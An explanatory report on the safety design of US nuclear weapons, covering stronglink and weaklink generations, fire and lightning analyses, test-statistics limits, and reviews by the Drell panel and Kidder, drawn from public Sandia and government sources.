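Plummer and Greenwood describe the hardware that Sandia and the other laboratories built from these ideas. A stronglink has a driver that supplies motion, a discriminator that checks the pattern, a part that controls the flow of energy, and a monitor that reports its position. The energy-control part, which opens or closes the path through the barrier, has changed the most between generations.

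In the first generation, developed in the early 1970s, this part was a set of electrical contacts. The correct pattern closed the contacts, which let electricity charge a capacitor in the firing system. The capacitor also served as the weaklink for fires.

This hardware did not fully achieve the aim in the 1972 paper, which was to place each weaklink close to its stronglink so that both would experience nearly the same accident. A shielded weaklink beside an exposed stronglink would, according to the paper, defeat the purpose of the pair. Plummer and Greenwood report that the capacitor was not always near the stronglink, so uneven heating could damage the stronglink first.

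A high enough voltage can also jump the gap between open contacts. In the early 1980s, engineers responded with the dual magnetic stronglink. Each of its two switches contains half of a transformer, a device that passes energy between circuits through a magnetic field. In the safe position, pieces of magnetic material are missing from the path between the transformer's two sides, so very little energy can cross. The correct pattern moves the pieces into place.

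The magnetic stronglink is a better entry point to the exclusion region because energy must meet stricter requirements to pass through it. Electricity can cross an open contact if the voltage is high enough. To cross a transformer, it must also be alternating or pulsed, and the magnetic path must be complete. Laboratories fielded this device in the weapon that, as of 1998, had most recently entered the stockpile.

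The second generation's designers also wanted simpler mechanisms with fewer parts, which would be cheaper to make and less likely to fail when needed. They kept the pattern-checking mechanical because they could predict how a mechanism would behave in an accident.

### The cables that left the region

A stronglink in the firing set protects everything beyond it only if energy cannot enter farther along. In many designs, cables run from the firing set through the barrier to the detonators on the explosive. Plummer and Greenwood explain that reviewers proposed several accidents that might expose these cables. Stray energy could then reach a detonator directly, bypassing every stronglink in the firing set.

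The 1972 paper had anticipated part of this. In its example, the exclusion region was next to the nuclear package, and the design had to ensure that any accident that separated the two would also permanently disconnect the detonators from one another. Like a weaklink, this design uses damage deliberately, but it depends on the accident separating the parts in the expected way.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of US weapons, moved a stronglink to the detonator end of the cable. This detonator stronglink controls a small explosive pellet that must sit between the detonator and the main charge to pass the detonation along. In the safe position the pellet is out of line, so even if stray current fires the detonator, the explosion should not reach the main charge.

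The detonator stronglink thus puts a barrier after the last electrical step. The pellet is also the weaklink for fires, which places the weaklink as close to the stronglink as possible. Two weapons received the device, and each also had an electrical-contact stronglink in its firing set. If a severe accident tore the firing set away from the explosive, the stronglink at the detonator would still be in place.

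### Firing with light

Optical firing was meant to address the risk from the cable more completely. In direct optical initiation, light sent through fibers sets off the detonators. Fibers don't conduct electricity, so one that leaves the exclusion region gives stray current no path back in. If a detonator responds only to intense light, electricity from a shorted battery or a live aircraft cable can't set it off directly.

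This goes further than the 1972 suggestion because the fibers would carry the energy that fires the weapon, rather than information, across the boundary. The light source would still need electricity, so designers would have to protect it with its own barrier and stronglinks. But they could concentrate on the light source and worry much less about the cables.

Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that direct optical initiation had been in advanced development since 1991, and that engineers were evaluating it for upgrades to older weapons. Sandia was also working on a tiny stronglink, made with microchip manufacturing methods, in which a pop-up mirror would control the light. In 2011 Donnell still listed optical initiation and an optical stronglink among evolving technologies. Neither source describes optical firing in a fielded weapon.

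### US weapons in 2026

The new safety architecture took far longer to adopt than to invent. Stevens records that when Carl Walske issued the safety limits in 1968, he wrote that they would not increase weapon development times or costs. That may have been a reasonable expectation for new designs, but according to Weaver, almost every weapon of the 1970s needed some alteration to meet the new approach fully. Both the military and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for these changes, and mostly waited until they replaced or modernized each weapon. By 1990, only half the stockpile had the new architecture.

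In 1998 the oldest weapons still had no stronglinks that required a distinctive signal, because their firing systems had no room for them. This is why Plummer and Greenwood write at such length about miniature motors and gears. The position has since improved. The Department of Defense now says that modern requirements call for two independent stronglinks in each firing set, and that all US warheads meet the numerical safety criteria. It adds that not every warhead type has every available safety feature.

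Public information about individual weapons is uneven. Weaver reports new stronglinks and weaklinks for the modernized W76-1 submarine-launched warhead and B61-12 bomb. An older list, *US Warheads*, lists the W76, W78 and W80 as having enhanced nuclear detonation safety, the official name for the approach built around the exclusion region. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The weapons will work* describes a new arming, fuzing and firing subsystem for the W88, another submarine-launched warhead, and a connector that protects against lightning.

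The best public evidence about newer programs is the requirements they must meet. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, keeps Walske's limits for new and refurbished weapons. Wolfgang says the laboratories use the exclusion-region approach to build and refurbish weapons, so the new programs very probably use it too, but the requirements do not specify which kind of stronglink each will have. The production dates below come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and Williams (2026), which is congressional testimony by the head of the agency that makes the weapons.

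| Weapon | Status in 2026 | Public evidence for the safety features |
|---|---|---|
| W76-1 | In the stockpile | New stronglinks and weaklinks (Weaver) |
| B61-12 | Modernization complete | New stronglinks and weaklinks (Weaver) |
| W88 Alt 370 | Last modernized unit finished in December 2025 | New firing subsystem and lightning connector (Los Alamos National Laboratory) |
| W78 and W80 | Existing types | Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (*US Warheads*) |
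| B61-13 | In full-scale production | Requirements for new and refurbished weapons |
| W80-4 | First complete warhead due in 2027 | Requirements for new and refurbished weapons |
| W87-1 and W93 | Production due in the early and mid-2030s | Requirements for new and refurbished weapons |

Weaver says that officials modernizing the B61-12 set aside more substantial safety changes because of their cost and development time. Design of new weapons had stopped in the early 1990s, and by the time work on the W76-1 began in the mid-2000s, the people doing the work had changed. Its engineers had to find out why earlier design choices had been made before they could make their own. The 2026 order requires continued research into safety improvements beyond the present architecture, but Weaver expects individual weapon programs to have difficulty supporting major changes.

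## A warhead in a fuel fire and the case for assured safety

A long enough fuel fire will destroy a stronglink. Burning jet fuel reaches about 1,000°C (1,800°F), according to the House Armed Services Committee's expert panel. In an illustration from Donnell's conference slides, the stronglink fails at 1,100°F. Sandia still claims that a weapon built this way stays safe in the fire. The claim depends on the weaklink, which in the same illustration is a capacitor that fails at 300°F.

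### The weapon at three temperatures

Suppose first that both parts warm together. Below 300°F the capacitor still works, so the weapon could detonate if energy reached the right place. The stronglinks and the rest of the barrier have to keep that energy out, just as they do in storage. Between 300°F and 1,100°F the capacitor has permanently failed and the stronglink still holds, either of which would prevent a detonation. Above 1,100°F the stronglink may let energy through, but the failed capacitor can't store it.

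The danger arises when the stronglink has failed but the capacitor still works. Oberkampf, in *Effect of delayed link failure on probability of loss of assured safety*, calls this state the loss of assured safety. It would not detonate the weapon by itself, since compatible energy would still have to reach the detonators, but the weapon's safety would then depend on luck.

The capacitor also has to stay dead once the fire is out, unlike the melted solder that reconnected circuits in Sandia's tests.

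Donnell labels the example a worst-case directional fire, one that heats the weapon from one side, so the two parts may not warm together. Some simple arithmetic shows how uneven the heating can be. Suppose both parts start at 70°F and each warms at a steady rate, $r_W$ for the weaklink and $r_S$ for the stronglink. The weaklink has to gain 230°F before the stronglink gains 1,030°F, so it fails first as long as

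$$\frac{r_W}{r_S} > \frac{300-70}{1100-70} \approx 0.22.$$

The weaklink could warm at a quarter of the stronglink's rate and still fail first. This condition does not depend on the fire's temperature or duration. A hotter fire makes both links fail sooner, and a short fire may not make either fail, but the order of failure stays the same.

### What Sandia means by "assured"

Donnell applies assured safety, a design that stays safe in any accident, to reactors, dams and electrical grids as well as weapons. For a nuclear weapon, it means that isolation has to last until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable, so a barrier that fails after that point is acceptable.

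*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) more cautiously describes assured safety as a way to build a strong technical basis for asserting that a weapon meets its requirements in the widest range of possible accidents. Those requirements still include Walske's numerical limits, which allow a small chance of failure. "Assured" therefore describes how engineers support the claim and does not mean that failure is impossible.

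According to *A thematic approach to system safety*, Sandia developed its method after realizing that standard engineering practice did not provide enough assurance for nuclear weapons. Applied to the fire, the argument has five steps:

1. The safety features work without anyone operating them. Brewer contrasts a car's air bag, which something has to trigger, with a physical barrier, which is already in its safe state. A locked stronglink resembles the barrier. The capacitor does have to change, from working to dead, but the fire causes that change without a sensor, a power supply or a command.

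2. The change depends on a property of the material. Donnell calls such properties first principles of physics and chemistry, and gives melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength as examples. Engineers can measure a melting point in a laboratory, and it will be the same in a crashed aircraft.

3. The failures happen in a fixed order, with a wide gap between them. The designers do not need to know exactly when the stronglink will fail, provided that the capacitor fails well before it.

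4. Only a few features are critical to safety, so engineers can give each one close attention. Donnell reports that Sandia gives these features a special designation, controls changes to their design more strictly and checks their materials and manufacture. Engineers also test samples throughout the weapon's life.

5. The designers therefore do not need a precise list of accidents. Any fire that heats the stronglink to 1,100°F should already have heated a capacitor beside it past 300°F, whether the fuel came from a truck, an aircraft or something nobody considered.

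The accident at Bunker Hill shows why the last step matters. Wolfgang points out that the bombs there went from extreme cold to intense heat, which the original designers had not anticipated. In the arithmetic above, a weapon that starts at −40°F needs a heating ratio of about 0.30 instead of 0.22. The cold uses up some of the margin, but the designers could have provided that margin without foreseeing an icy taxiway.

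The fifth step is the easiest to overstate. Donnell defines a weaklink as a part that fails predictably in *specific* abnormal environments. A capacitor that melts at 300°F gives no protection in an accident that crushes the barrier but leaves the capacitor cool and intact. For every kind of stress that could defeat the barrier, designers need either a weaklink that fails sooner or a good reason to think the barrier will hold. They therefore work from a list of physical stresses, such as heat, crushing and high voltage, instead of a list of accidents. The list of stresses is much shorter and easier to check, but it could still be incomplete.

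### Why tests cannot show one in a million

Engineers could in principle check the claim by burning weapons and counting the unsafe outcomes. The calculation for the 32 accidents also gives the number of tests they would need. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $p$, they need $n$ tests without an unsafe outcome, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and may be tempted to report its rate as zero.

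| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free tests for 50% confidence | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 700 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 700,000 | About 3,000,000 |

A single unsafe outcome would raise the last figure to about 4.7 million.

Wolfgang's estimate that demonstrating a one-in-a-million failure rate would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts is therefore too low by the usual standard. Wolfgang gives no confidence level, but 100,000 tests without a failure would support that rate with only about 10 percent confidence. The need for more tests strengthens Wolfgang's argument against relying on a single stronglink.

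Wolfgang's alternative of two stronglinks also looks harder, since 3,000 destructive tests of each would still be a very large program. Brewer says that 700 tests would give 50 percent confidence for only one particular set of conditions. A fire after a crash and a fire after a flood would each need their own tests. Brewer concludes that a standard test program cannot prove that the numerical requirements have been met. Engineers instead assert that they have met them, based on physical first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

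Limited testing can support such a strong assertion partly because engineers can measure margins as well as count how many parts pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they heat 50 sample capacitors and all of them fail, as intended, between 285°F and 315°F. Counting 50 successes shows only that the chance of a capacitor not failing when it should is probably below 6 percent. But the measurements also show that the capacitors all fail close to the expected temperature. Ordinary variation between parts is very unlikely to produce one that survives to 1,100°F, about 800°F hotter than the rest.

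A capacitor could still survive the fire if the factory used the wrong material or the designers put it somewhere the heat does not reach. Testing correctly made capacitors would not reveal either mistake, so the safety argument depends heavily on manufacturing controls and the position of the parts.

### Two locks in the same fire

In a severe fire, the two stronglinks no longer fail independently, because heat that has softened one has probably damaged the other too. Once the fire is bad enough, Wolfgang stops assuming that each stronglink has a failure rate of one in a thousand and describes their protection as unknown but lower. In Wolfgang's example of a burning truck and a fallen power line, the weaklink alone has to keep the risk to one in a million.

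Wolfgang rejects a single stronglink with a failure rate of one in a million because nobody could verify it, yet relies on a single weaklink to reach the same figure. More confidence in the weaklink is reasonable because its capacitor only has to be destroyed by heat, while a stronglink has to recognize a complex signal and resist many kinds of damage. But that confidence comes from physics and control of the materials, since nobody has measured the one-in-a-million rate.

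Independence matters most before the fire reaches that stage, and in accidents without a fire. In slides from 2014, Brewer suggests asking whether a change to the electrical energy or information that opens the stronglinks would require engineers to modify one safety feature or both. If both, the two may share a weakness. The 2018 slides also recommend different materials, different orientations for otherwise similar parts, different design teams, and separate reviewers who search for hidden connections between the designs.

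### When the order could reverse

The fire calculation assumed that the capacitor warms at least about a fifth as fast as the stronglink. Early weapons did not always guarantee this because, as Plummer and Greenwood noted, the capacitor was not always near the stronglink. A crash could also break the weapon apart, leaving the stronglink in the fire and the capacitor outside it. The heating ratio would then be close to zero, and the 800°F gap would not help. The detonator stronglink, with its built-in weaklink, addressed this problem.

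Time can also matter, because some parts do not fail as soon as they reach their failure temperature. Oberkampf's work deals with this delay. Suppose both parts warm at 50°F a minute. The stronglink reaches 1,100°F 16 minutes after the capacitor reaches 300°F, so a capacitor that takes ten minutes to fail still fails first. In a more intense fire that warms both parts at 200°F a minute, the gap is only four minutes, and the same capacitor fails too late. These rates are invented, but they show that the intensity of the fire matters again if the weaklink fails slowly. A good weaklink therefore needs to fail quickly as well as at a low temperature.

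Sandia has studied these possibilities mathematically. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, developed ways to calculate the chance that a system with several weaklinks and stronglinks fails to work as intended in a fire. For one of each, the central quantity is

$$P(t_S < t_W),$$

the chance that the stronglink's failure time $t_S$ comes before the weaklink's failure time $t_W$. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2022), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure*, extended the work to parts that can fail in several ways, some of them delayed.

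Such calculations apply to a specified set of accident conditions, because the engineers need to know how quickly each part warms. They bring back some of the detail that the general argument was supposed to make unnecessary. It is sensible to use the general argument to guide the design and the calculations to check whether the parts would still fail in the intended order in particular fires that might disrupt it.

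### Surprises that the design may not cover

Donnell's slides end with a list of challenges, including whether Sandia understands normal and abnormal environments well enough. Donnell asks whether there are "Black Swans lurking" and mentions Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami had wrecked earlier that year. The accompanying paper acknowledges that every design falls short in some ways of the perfection that "assured safety" implies. Wolfgang similarly writes that no weapon is completely safe, and that the approach *may* protect against accidents engineers have not imagined.

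These doubts are compatible with the case for assured safety if they concern unfamiliar accidents that produce familiar stresses, such as a strange sequence of events that ends in a fire. A stress that nobody considered and a mistake about how a material or device behaves are harder cases. A longer list of accidents would not necessarily help with either one.

In 1990, the House panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell gave an example of such a mistake. Weapons scientists had long used two-dimensional computer models to predict how an accidental explosion might develop. Three-dimensional models became practical in the late 1980s and showed that the older ones were inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than the scientists had believed. The new results concerned the explosive and nuclear parts, so they did not reveal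 a fault in the exclusion region. But they show that experts who know a weapon very well can be wrong about its physics for many years.

### What the Drell panel accepted and rejected

Drell's panel thought well of the exclusion region. It called the combination of stronglinks and a weaklink a relatively simple and inexpensive technical solution to premature arming. It also accepted that analysis and tests gave confidence that a single stronglink's failure rate was below one in a thousand.

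The panel was much more skeptical about the overall numbers. It called it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that the risk was as low as one in a million. Weapons were too complex to model in every detail, and nobody could anticipate every accident. The panel still found the numerical limits useful as demanding targets, but saw "nothing magic" about them.

The panel called for better data, careful analysis and organized opposition. In a dispute, it wanted officials to require proof that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It recommended joint "Red Teams" from the Defense and Energy Departments to look for dangers that the designers had missed, with no members drawn from the team developing the weapon. The panel was concerned that the military service using a weapon always chaired the existing joint safety group,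 and that many of the group's members reported to that service.

Nearly three decades later, Brewer concedes the panel's main point about numbers by saying that Sandia asserts safety and cannot prove it through testing. To address bias, Brewer points to an assessment department with its own funding and managers, which reports directly to Sandia's executives and can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety. This gives reviewers some protection from the designers, though both groups work for the same laboratory.

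The panel asked for fault trees that covered all threatening environments, but Sandia had developed its approach partly because earlier fault trees multiplied numbers that nobody could justify. Donnell keeps fault trees but uses them only to identify the features whose failure would matter most. That seems the better use, because a fault tree can show that the capacitor's position is critical even when nobody can say how often an accident will separate it from the stronglink.

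### What the barrier does not prevent

A fire can set off the chemical explosive without electricity. Brewer calls this a "back door" to detonation because it bypasses the detonators, the firing system and every stronglink designed to control them. A separate requirement, that the weapon be safe if the explosive goes off at one point, is meant to prevent a significant nuclear yield in this case, but the explosion can still scatter plutonium.

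The House panel estimated that such an explosion could contaminate about 100 square kilometers downwind, compared with about one square kilometer if the weapon burned without exploding. An explosion turns more of the plutonium into particles small enough to inhale. Published estimates of the cleanup cost started at around half a billion dollars.

Kidder (1991), *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, shows the limits of the exclusion region. Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, credited enhanced electrical isolation, another name for the same approach, with reducing the chance of accidental electrical firing to less than one in a million per accident. But a warhead with only this protection received a C on Kidder's scale from A to D. The W88, then one of the newest warheads in the stockpile, got this grade. A B also required insensitive high explosive, which is much harder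 to set off by fire or impact. An A required a fire-resistant pit as well, with a metal shell that keeps molten plutonium from escaping.

Both additions have drawbacks. Insensitive explosive contains about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. A fire-resistant pit can contain plutonium through several hours of burning jet fuel, but not if the explosive detonates. Kidder notes that rocket propellant can burn at about 2,000°C, which might melt the pit's shell.

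Drell's panel wanted insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile that aircraft carried. Kidder agreed about the explosive but opposed relying on the pits. Fitting them to existing weapons would have required rebuilding many warheads and probably a nuclear test for each type. Kidder proposed banning the transport of nuclear weapons by air in peacetime, and keeping them off aircraft that were refueling, starting their engines or standing near active runways. Aircraft had been involved in 84 percent of the recorded accidents, so such rules could remove much of the danger quickly. But they would work only while people followed them, and Kidder limited them to peacetime. A fire-resistant pit would still offer protection in a crisis, when crews might be loading weapons in a hurry.

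The government adopted part of the panel's program. The AAAS and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013) records a December 2012 meeting of weapons scientists, officials and outside experts. By then all air-carried weapons had insensitive explosive, but only two warhead types had fire-resistant pits. The Navy had declined insensitive explosive for the modernized W76, arguing that its warheads faced fewer risks than bombs on aircraft. There was still no numerical limit on the chance of scattering plutonium in an accident.

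Most participants were not greatly worried about the safety of existing warheads, but they disagreed about explosions that begin at several points almost simultaneously, which the one-point requirement does not cover. The government had developed protection against these and proposed it for the B61 bomb, but the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body overseeing the stockpile, decided against it. Some participants considered such an explosion too unlikely to justify the change, while others thought the protection was worth exploring no matter how remote the danger was. Donnell had reported in 2011 that designers had to evaluate this possibility but had no specific design requirement to meet.

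## Lightning striking a metal case

A fire usually heats a weapon slowly enough for the weaklink to fail before the barrier does. Lightning can burn a hole in a thin metal wall in a fraction of a second, while the parts behind it are still cool and able to work. A weaklink designed for fires then does little to help, and safety depends on the stronglinks and on how much electricity gets through the damaged case, which Sandia has measured directly.

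### How a metal wall keeps fields out

When lightning strikes a closed metal case, the current flows through the metal from where it enters to where it leaves. The fast-changing part of the current stays close to the outer surface. Its changing magnetic field drives further currents in the metal, which oppose the change and cancel most of the field before it reaches the inside.

The field weakens exponentially with depth. The skin depth is the distance over which it falls to about 37 percent of its strength at the surface:

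$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\omega \mu \sigma}}$$

Here $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the frequency, $\mu$ is the metal's magnetic permeability and $\sigma$ is its electrical conductivity. A thickness $d$ of metal reduces the field to a fraction $e^{-d/\delta}$ of its original strength. The skin depth is smaller when the field changes faster or the metal conducts better.

Take an aluminum wall 1.19 mm thick. At a frequency of 1 MHz the skin depth is about 0.085 mm, so the wall is 14 skin depths thick:

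$$e^{-1.19/0.085} \approx 8 \times 10^{-7}$$

Only about a millionth of the field gets through. At 10 kHz the skin depth is 0.85 mm, and about a quarter of the field gets through the same wall. These figures assume fairly pure aluminum. *Useful Equations for Calculating the Induced Voltage Inside a Faraday Cage* (Jorgenson and Warne, 2001) uses a conductivity about a quarter lower for a common alloy, which raises these fractions to about six millionths and 30 percent.

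A lightning stroke contains both fast and slow changes, and a metal wall blocks the fast ones better than the slow ones. Warne, in *Magnetic field diffusion modeling of a small enclosed firing system*, explains that a metal barrier slows the rise of the magnetic field inside but typically does not keep the field out. The slower rise reduces the voltage induced in a loop of wire, which depends on how quickly the field changes. For severe lightning flowing along an unbroken aluminum wall 1.5 mm thick, Jorgenson and Warne calculate about 260 volts in a cable running for 0.3 meters along the other side.

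The skin-depth calculation is a simplification because it considers one frequency at a time and treats the wall as a flat, continuous sheet, whereas a real case has a lid, bolts and holes.

### Seams often matter more than walls

The Faraday cages that Jorgenson and Warne had analyzed were all separate pieces of metal joined together. At a bolted seam, the current has to detour through the nearest bolts, and its magnetic field enters through the gap between them. In their example, lightning strikes midway between two bolts half a meter apart, where the gap is 1 mm wide and 25 mm deep. The gap has an inductance $L$ of 5.45 nanohenries, which relates the voltage across it to the rate at which the current changes. In a severe stroke the current can rise by 400,000 amperes in a microsecond, so

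$$V = L\,\frac{dI}{dt} = (5.45 \times 10^{-9}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2{,}200 \text{ volts}.$$

That is more than eight times the voltage from leakage through the solid wall. A round viewing hole 10 cm across produces an even higher voltage, about 5,200 volts, if lightning strikes its edge.

Designers can reduce these voltages without thickening the metal. Halving the distance between the bolts roughly halves the voltage at the seam. *Lightning Induced Interior Fields And Voltage Bounds For Coaxial Topologies* (Warne, San Martin and Glover, 2025) calculates that filling a door gap with a highly conductive gasket typically makes the voltage much smaller. Keeping every loop of wire at least 10 cm behind the viewing hole reduces the 5,200 volts to about 1,200.

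These figures are upper bounds, because they assume that a loop of wire inside the cage captures all of the magnetic field entering through the opening. The voltage would also have to cross whatever insulation surrounds the contents. Jorgenson and Warne estimate that a 15 cm air gap could withstand about 97,000 volts. A leaky seam can therefore be acceptable under the same permitted-leakage rule as the rest of the barrier.

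Neither distance nor a thick wall helps much if a metal rod passes through the wall inside an insulating sleeve. Lightning could strike the rod and drive a large current straight to the contents. Jorgenson and Warne strongly discourage such penetrations. They insist that the plunger on some containers, which sticks out when something is inside, be made of an insulator. The 1972 Sandia paper dealt with the same danger by requiring a switch in every conductor that entered the exclusion region.

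### How lightning melts a hole

A lightning flash usually consists of several return strokes, each carrying tens of thousands of amperes for a tiny fraction of a second. A much weaker continuing current may flow between the strokes and after the last one. *Lightning Burnthrough to Containment Breach of 55-Gallon TRU Waste Drums* (Martinez and Pretorius, 2021) describes a median flash as four strokes separated by three 60-millisecond periods of continuing current. The median stroke peaks at 30,000 amperes. Sandia's analysts use a worst case of a 200,000-ampere stroke and a continuing current of 800 amperes for half a second.

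The continuing current does most of the melting, although it is hundreds of times weaker than the strokes. Electric charge is current multiplied by time, so 800 amperes for half a second transfers 400 coulombs. A 100,000-ampere stroke in the laboratory transferred only about 14 coulombs. The continuing current also heats one area long enough for the metal to melt through.

Martinez and Pretorius tested this on painted steel drums designed to hold radioactive waste. A stroke of about 113,000 amperes blasted through the paint and melted some of the surface, but left no hole. Continuing currents of 300 to 500 amperes pierced the drums' 1.5 mm steel after transferring 18 to 71 coulombs, which takes about 0.04 to 0.14 seconds at 500 amperes. The 2.7 mm steel ring that clamps the lid in place did not burn through, even in tests meant to represent an extreme flash.

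The type of metal matters as well as its thickness. Jorgenson and Warne cite German tests in which severe continuing current easily burned through 4.8 mm of aluminum but did not penetrate the same thickness of steel. The skin-depth formula cannot predict this difference because it holds only if the metal stays in place.

### The 1994 experiments

Schnetzer, Fisher and Dinallo (1994), in *Measured Responses of Internal Enclosures and Cables Due to Burnthrough Penetration*, looked for practical upper bounds on the voltage and current that could reach a part directly behind such a hole. They arranged for lightning to pierce the weapon's case every time and did not estimate how likely that was.

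The Sandia Lightning Simulator in Albuquerque makes its strokes with Marx generators, which are banks of capacitors that charge side by side and then discharge in series, so their voltages add up. A separate generator supplies the continuing current. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Lightning lab*, the simulator can produce a first stroke of up to 200,000 amperes and a second of up to 100,000, with several hundred amperes of continuing current between them. The laboratory runs 200 to 300 tests a year. Some involve the steel reinforcement in concrete walls, which can act as a cage around a whole building, as at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. Larry Schneider, a senior manager at Sandia, says that theory and computer models contribute, but that confidence in the weapons' safety ultimately comes from testing because the physics is so complex.

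The test object was an aluminum cylinder with a replaceable front plate 1.19 mm thick. Behind the plate, the team placed a brass collector to represent an internal part of a weapon, such as the housing of its firing set. They varied the gap between the plate and the collector from 5 to 30 mm. In some tests they put a flat cable behind the plate instead.

To find the highest voltage, the team insulated the collector from the case so that charge could build up on it. To find the highest current, they connected the collector to the case, which gave the current an easy path.

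Schnetzer and colleagues judged the voltages well below any level they expected to threaten nuclear safety. The collector reached at most 77 volts with one stroke followed by about 500 amperes of continuing current. It reached 126 volts with a 50,000-ampere stroke followed by 100 milliseconds of continuing current and then a 100,000-ampere stroke. The highest reading on the cable was 46 volts.

The team suggested that the lightning arc kept the voltages low. Once the plate burned through, hot, electrically conducting gas from the arc filled the space behind the plate and connected the collector to the case. Charge could then drain away almost as soon as it arrived. The repeated rises and falls in the recorded voltage fit this explanation, although the team did not test it separately.

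The currents were more worrying. When the team connected the collector to the case, as much as 307 amperes flowed through it, a large share of the continuing current that struck the plate. The cable carried 69 amperes in a similar test. A low voltage on an insulated part is therefore a poor guide to the current through a grounded one, because the connection that stops voltage from building up also gives current a path into the part. In two tests, however, the team covered the collector with a 1.6 mm layer of silicone rubber and detected no current.

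They also found a danger they had not set out to measure. When the collector was 10 mm behind the plate, the second stroke heated the trapped air so suddenly that the plate bulged outward. Such a shock might damage nearby parts even if very little electricity reached them. The team recommended that lightning assessments of individual weapons account for this shock. The electrical measurements alone would not have revealed it, which is a good reason to examine the hardware as well as the readings after a test.

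### What changed in 2012

In *Protection Characteristics of a Faraday Cage Compromised by Lightning Burnthrough* (2012), Warne, Jorgenson and colleagues repeated the earlier tests in the same simulator, with an aluminum plate 1.27 mm thick. They added high-speed cameras and then tried longer continuing currents. They measured several hundred volts behind the plate.

The 1994 team had written that 100 milliseconds of continuing current ensured that the plate would burn through fully before the second stroke. Cameras contradicted this important assumption in 2012. A camera looking inside the cylinder recorded light after about 25 milliseconds, so small openings did form early. But a camera outside showed no obvious hole just before the second stroke, so the stroke itself had to break through the softened metal.

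When the team waited 500 milliseconds instead, they could see a hole about half an inch across before the second stroke. The current that then reached the collector was larger and rose faster. A plate with a half-inch hole drilled in advance gave a similar result, which supports the idea that the important difference was whether the hole was already open.

The longer wait represents a rarer kind of flash, in which a strong continuing current has plenty of time to open a hole before another stroke arrives. The 100 milliseconds used in 1994 was already longer than the 60-millisecond periods in a median flash, but a team looking for an upper bound also needs to test the rare flash.

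The simulator could produce only two strokes per test, and the first normally had to start the arc. Warne and colleagues instead started the continuing current with a thin wire that quickly vaporized, which left both strokes for later. The first could then enlarge the hole and the second could send energy through it. In one test they waited about 900 milliseconds before the first stroke. The voltage on the metal collector was two to three times as high as in their earlier tests. A cable test with a somewhat less severe continuing current gave the highest voltage of all.

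Partway through the project, they noticed that the simulator's voltage rose before its current did, so their recording equipment might be starting too late to catch a brief early voltage spike. They began triggering the equipment from the laser signal that fired the simulator. The early voltages they recorded rose in less than 10 nanoseconds. The 1994 equipment had taken a reading every 20 nanoseconds, so it could have missed the top of such a spike even if it had started in time.

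| | Schnetzer and colleagues, 1994 | Warne and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of aluminum plate | 1.19 mm | 1.27 mm |
| Continuing current before a later stroke | 100 milliseconds | 100 to about 900 milliseconds |
| Evidence of when the hole opened | Electrical readings | Electrical readings and high-speed cameras |
| Highest voltage on an insulated part | 126 volts on the collector, 46 volts on a cable | Several hundred volts, always below 1,000 |
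| Highest current through a grounded part | 307 amperes | Slightly over 1,000 amperes |

The 2012 report gives 176 volts for the shot that the 1994 report lists at 126 volts, and it does not explain the difference. Even the higher figure is well below the new maximum.

### How far to trust the numbers

The higher voltages show that 126 volts, the highest value for the flashes the 1994 team simulated, is not an upper bound for lightning in general. They do not mean that the team measured badly.

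The 1994 data already contained a hint of this. In one test, a 43,000-ampere stroke struck a plate with a hole about 3 mm wide drilled in it, and left 8.7 billionths of a coulomb on the collector. The collector's capacitance, which relates its charge to its voltage, was about 85 trillionths of a farad. The voltage was therefore

$$V = \frac{Q}{C} = \frac{8.7 \times 10^{-9}}{85 \times 10^{-12}} \approx 102 \text{ volts}.$$

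If the voltage grows in proportion to the current, a 200,000-ampere stroke would produce about 475 volts, which is in the range the later study found.

Warne and colleagues also estimated how much voltage could arise without any arc passing through the hole. They applied small, controlled pulses to a plate with a drilled hole and scaled up the results. For extreme lightning, they estimated that the changing magnetic field alone would induce about 320 volts in a cable behind the hole. A similar calculation for the electric field gave about 225 volts. Their theoretical models agreed reasonably well with the small-scale measurements. These estimates make a leak of several hundred volts more believable than the simulator readings alone would, but scaling up assumes that no new effects appear at higher levels.

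The 1994 claim was easy to correct because it was specific. It gave a voltage at a known distance behind a plate of known thickness, after a flash that the simulator could reproduce. Another team could rebuild the apparatus, change the timing and check whether they measured the same voltage. They could not have tested the probabilities in the old fault trees this way. A claim that a case is "lightning-proof" would also have been much harder to correct, because it does not specify what to measure.

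The newer figures depend on their test conditions too. Both studies were of a hole burned through flat aluminum, so their voltages do not apply to a badly fitting seam, where the calculated voltage can be several times higher. Warne and colleagues had planned tests with 200,000-ampere strokes, the most severe the simulator can produce, but ran out of time to complete them. Their finding that the voltage stayed below 1,000 volts therefore comes from weaker strokes, mostly of about 50,000 to 110,000 amperes.

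## Assembly rooms at the Pantex plant

The Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, assembles, refurbishes and dismantles US nuclear weapons. When technicians there take a weapon apart, they remove parts of its energy barrier. At some stages the chemical explosive and the nuclear material are still together, but the metal case that would have carried lightning around them is gone. The room must then provide some of that protection.

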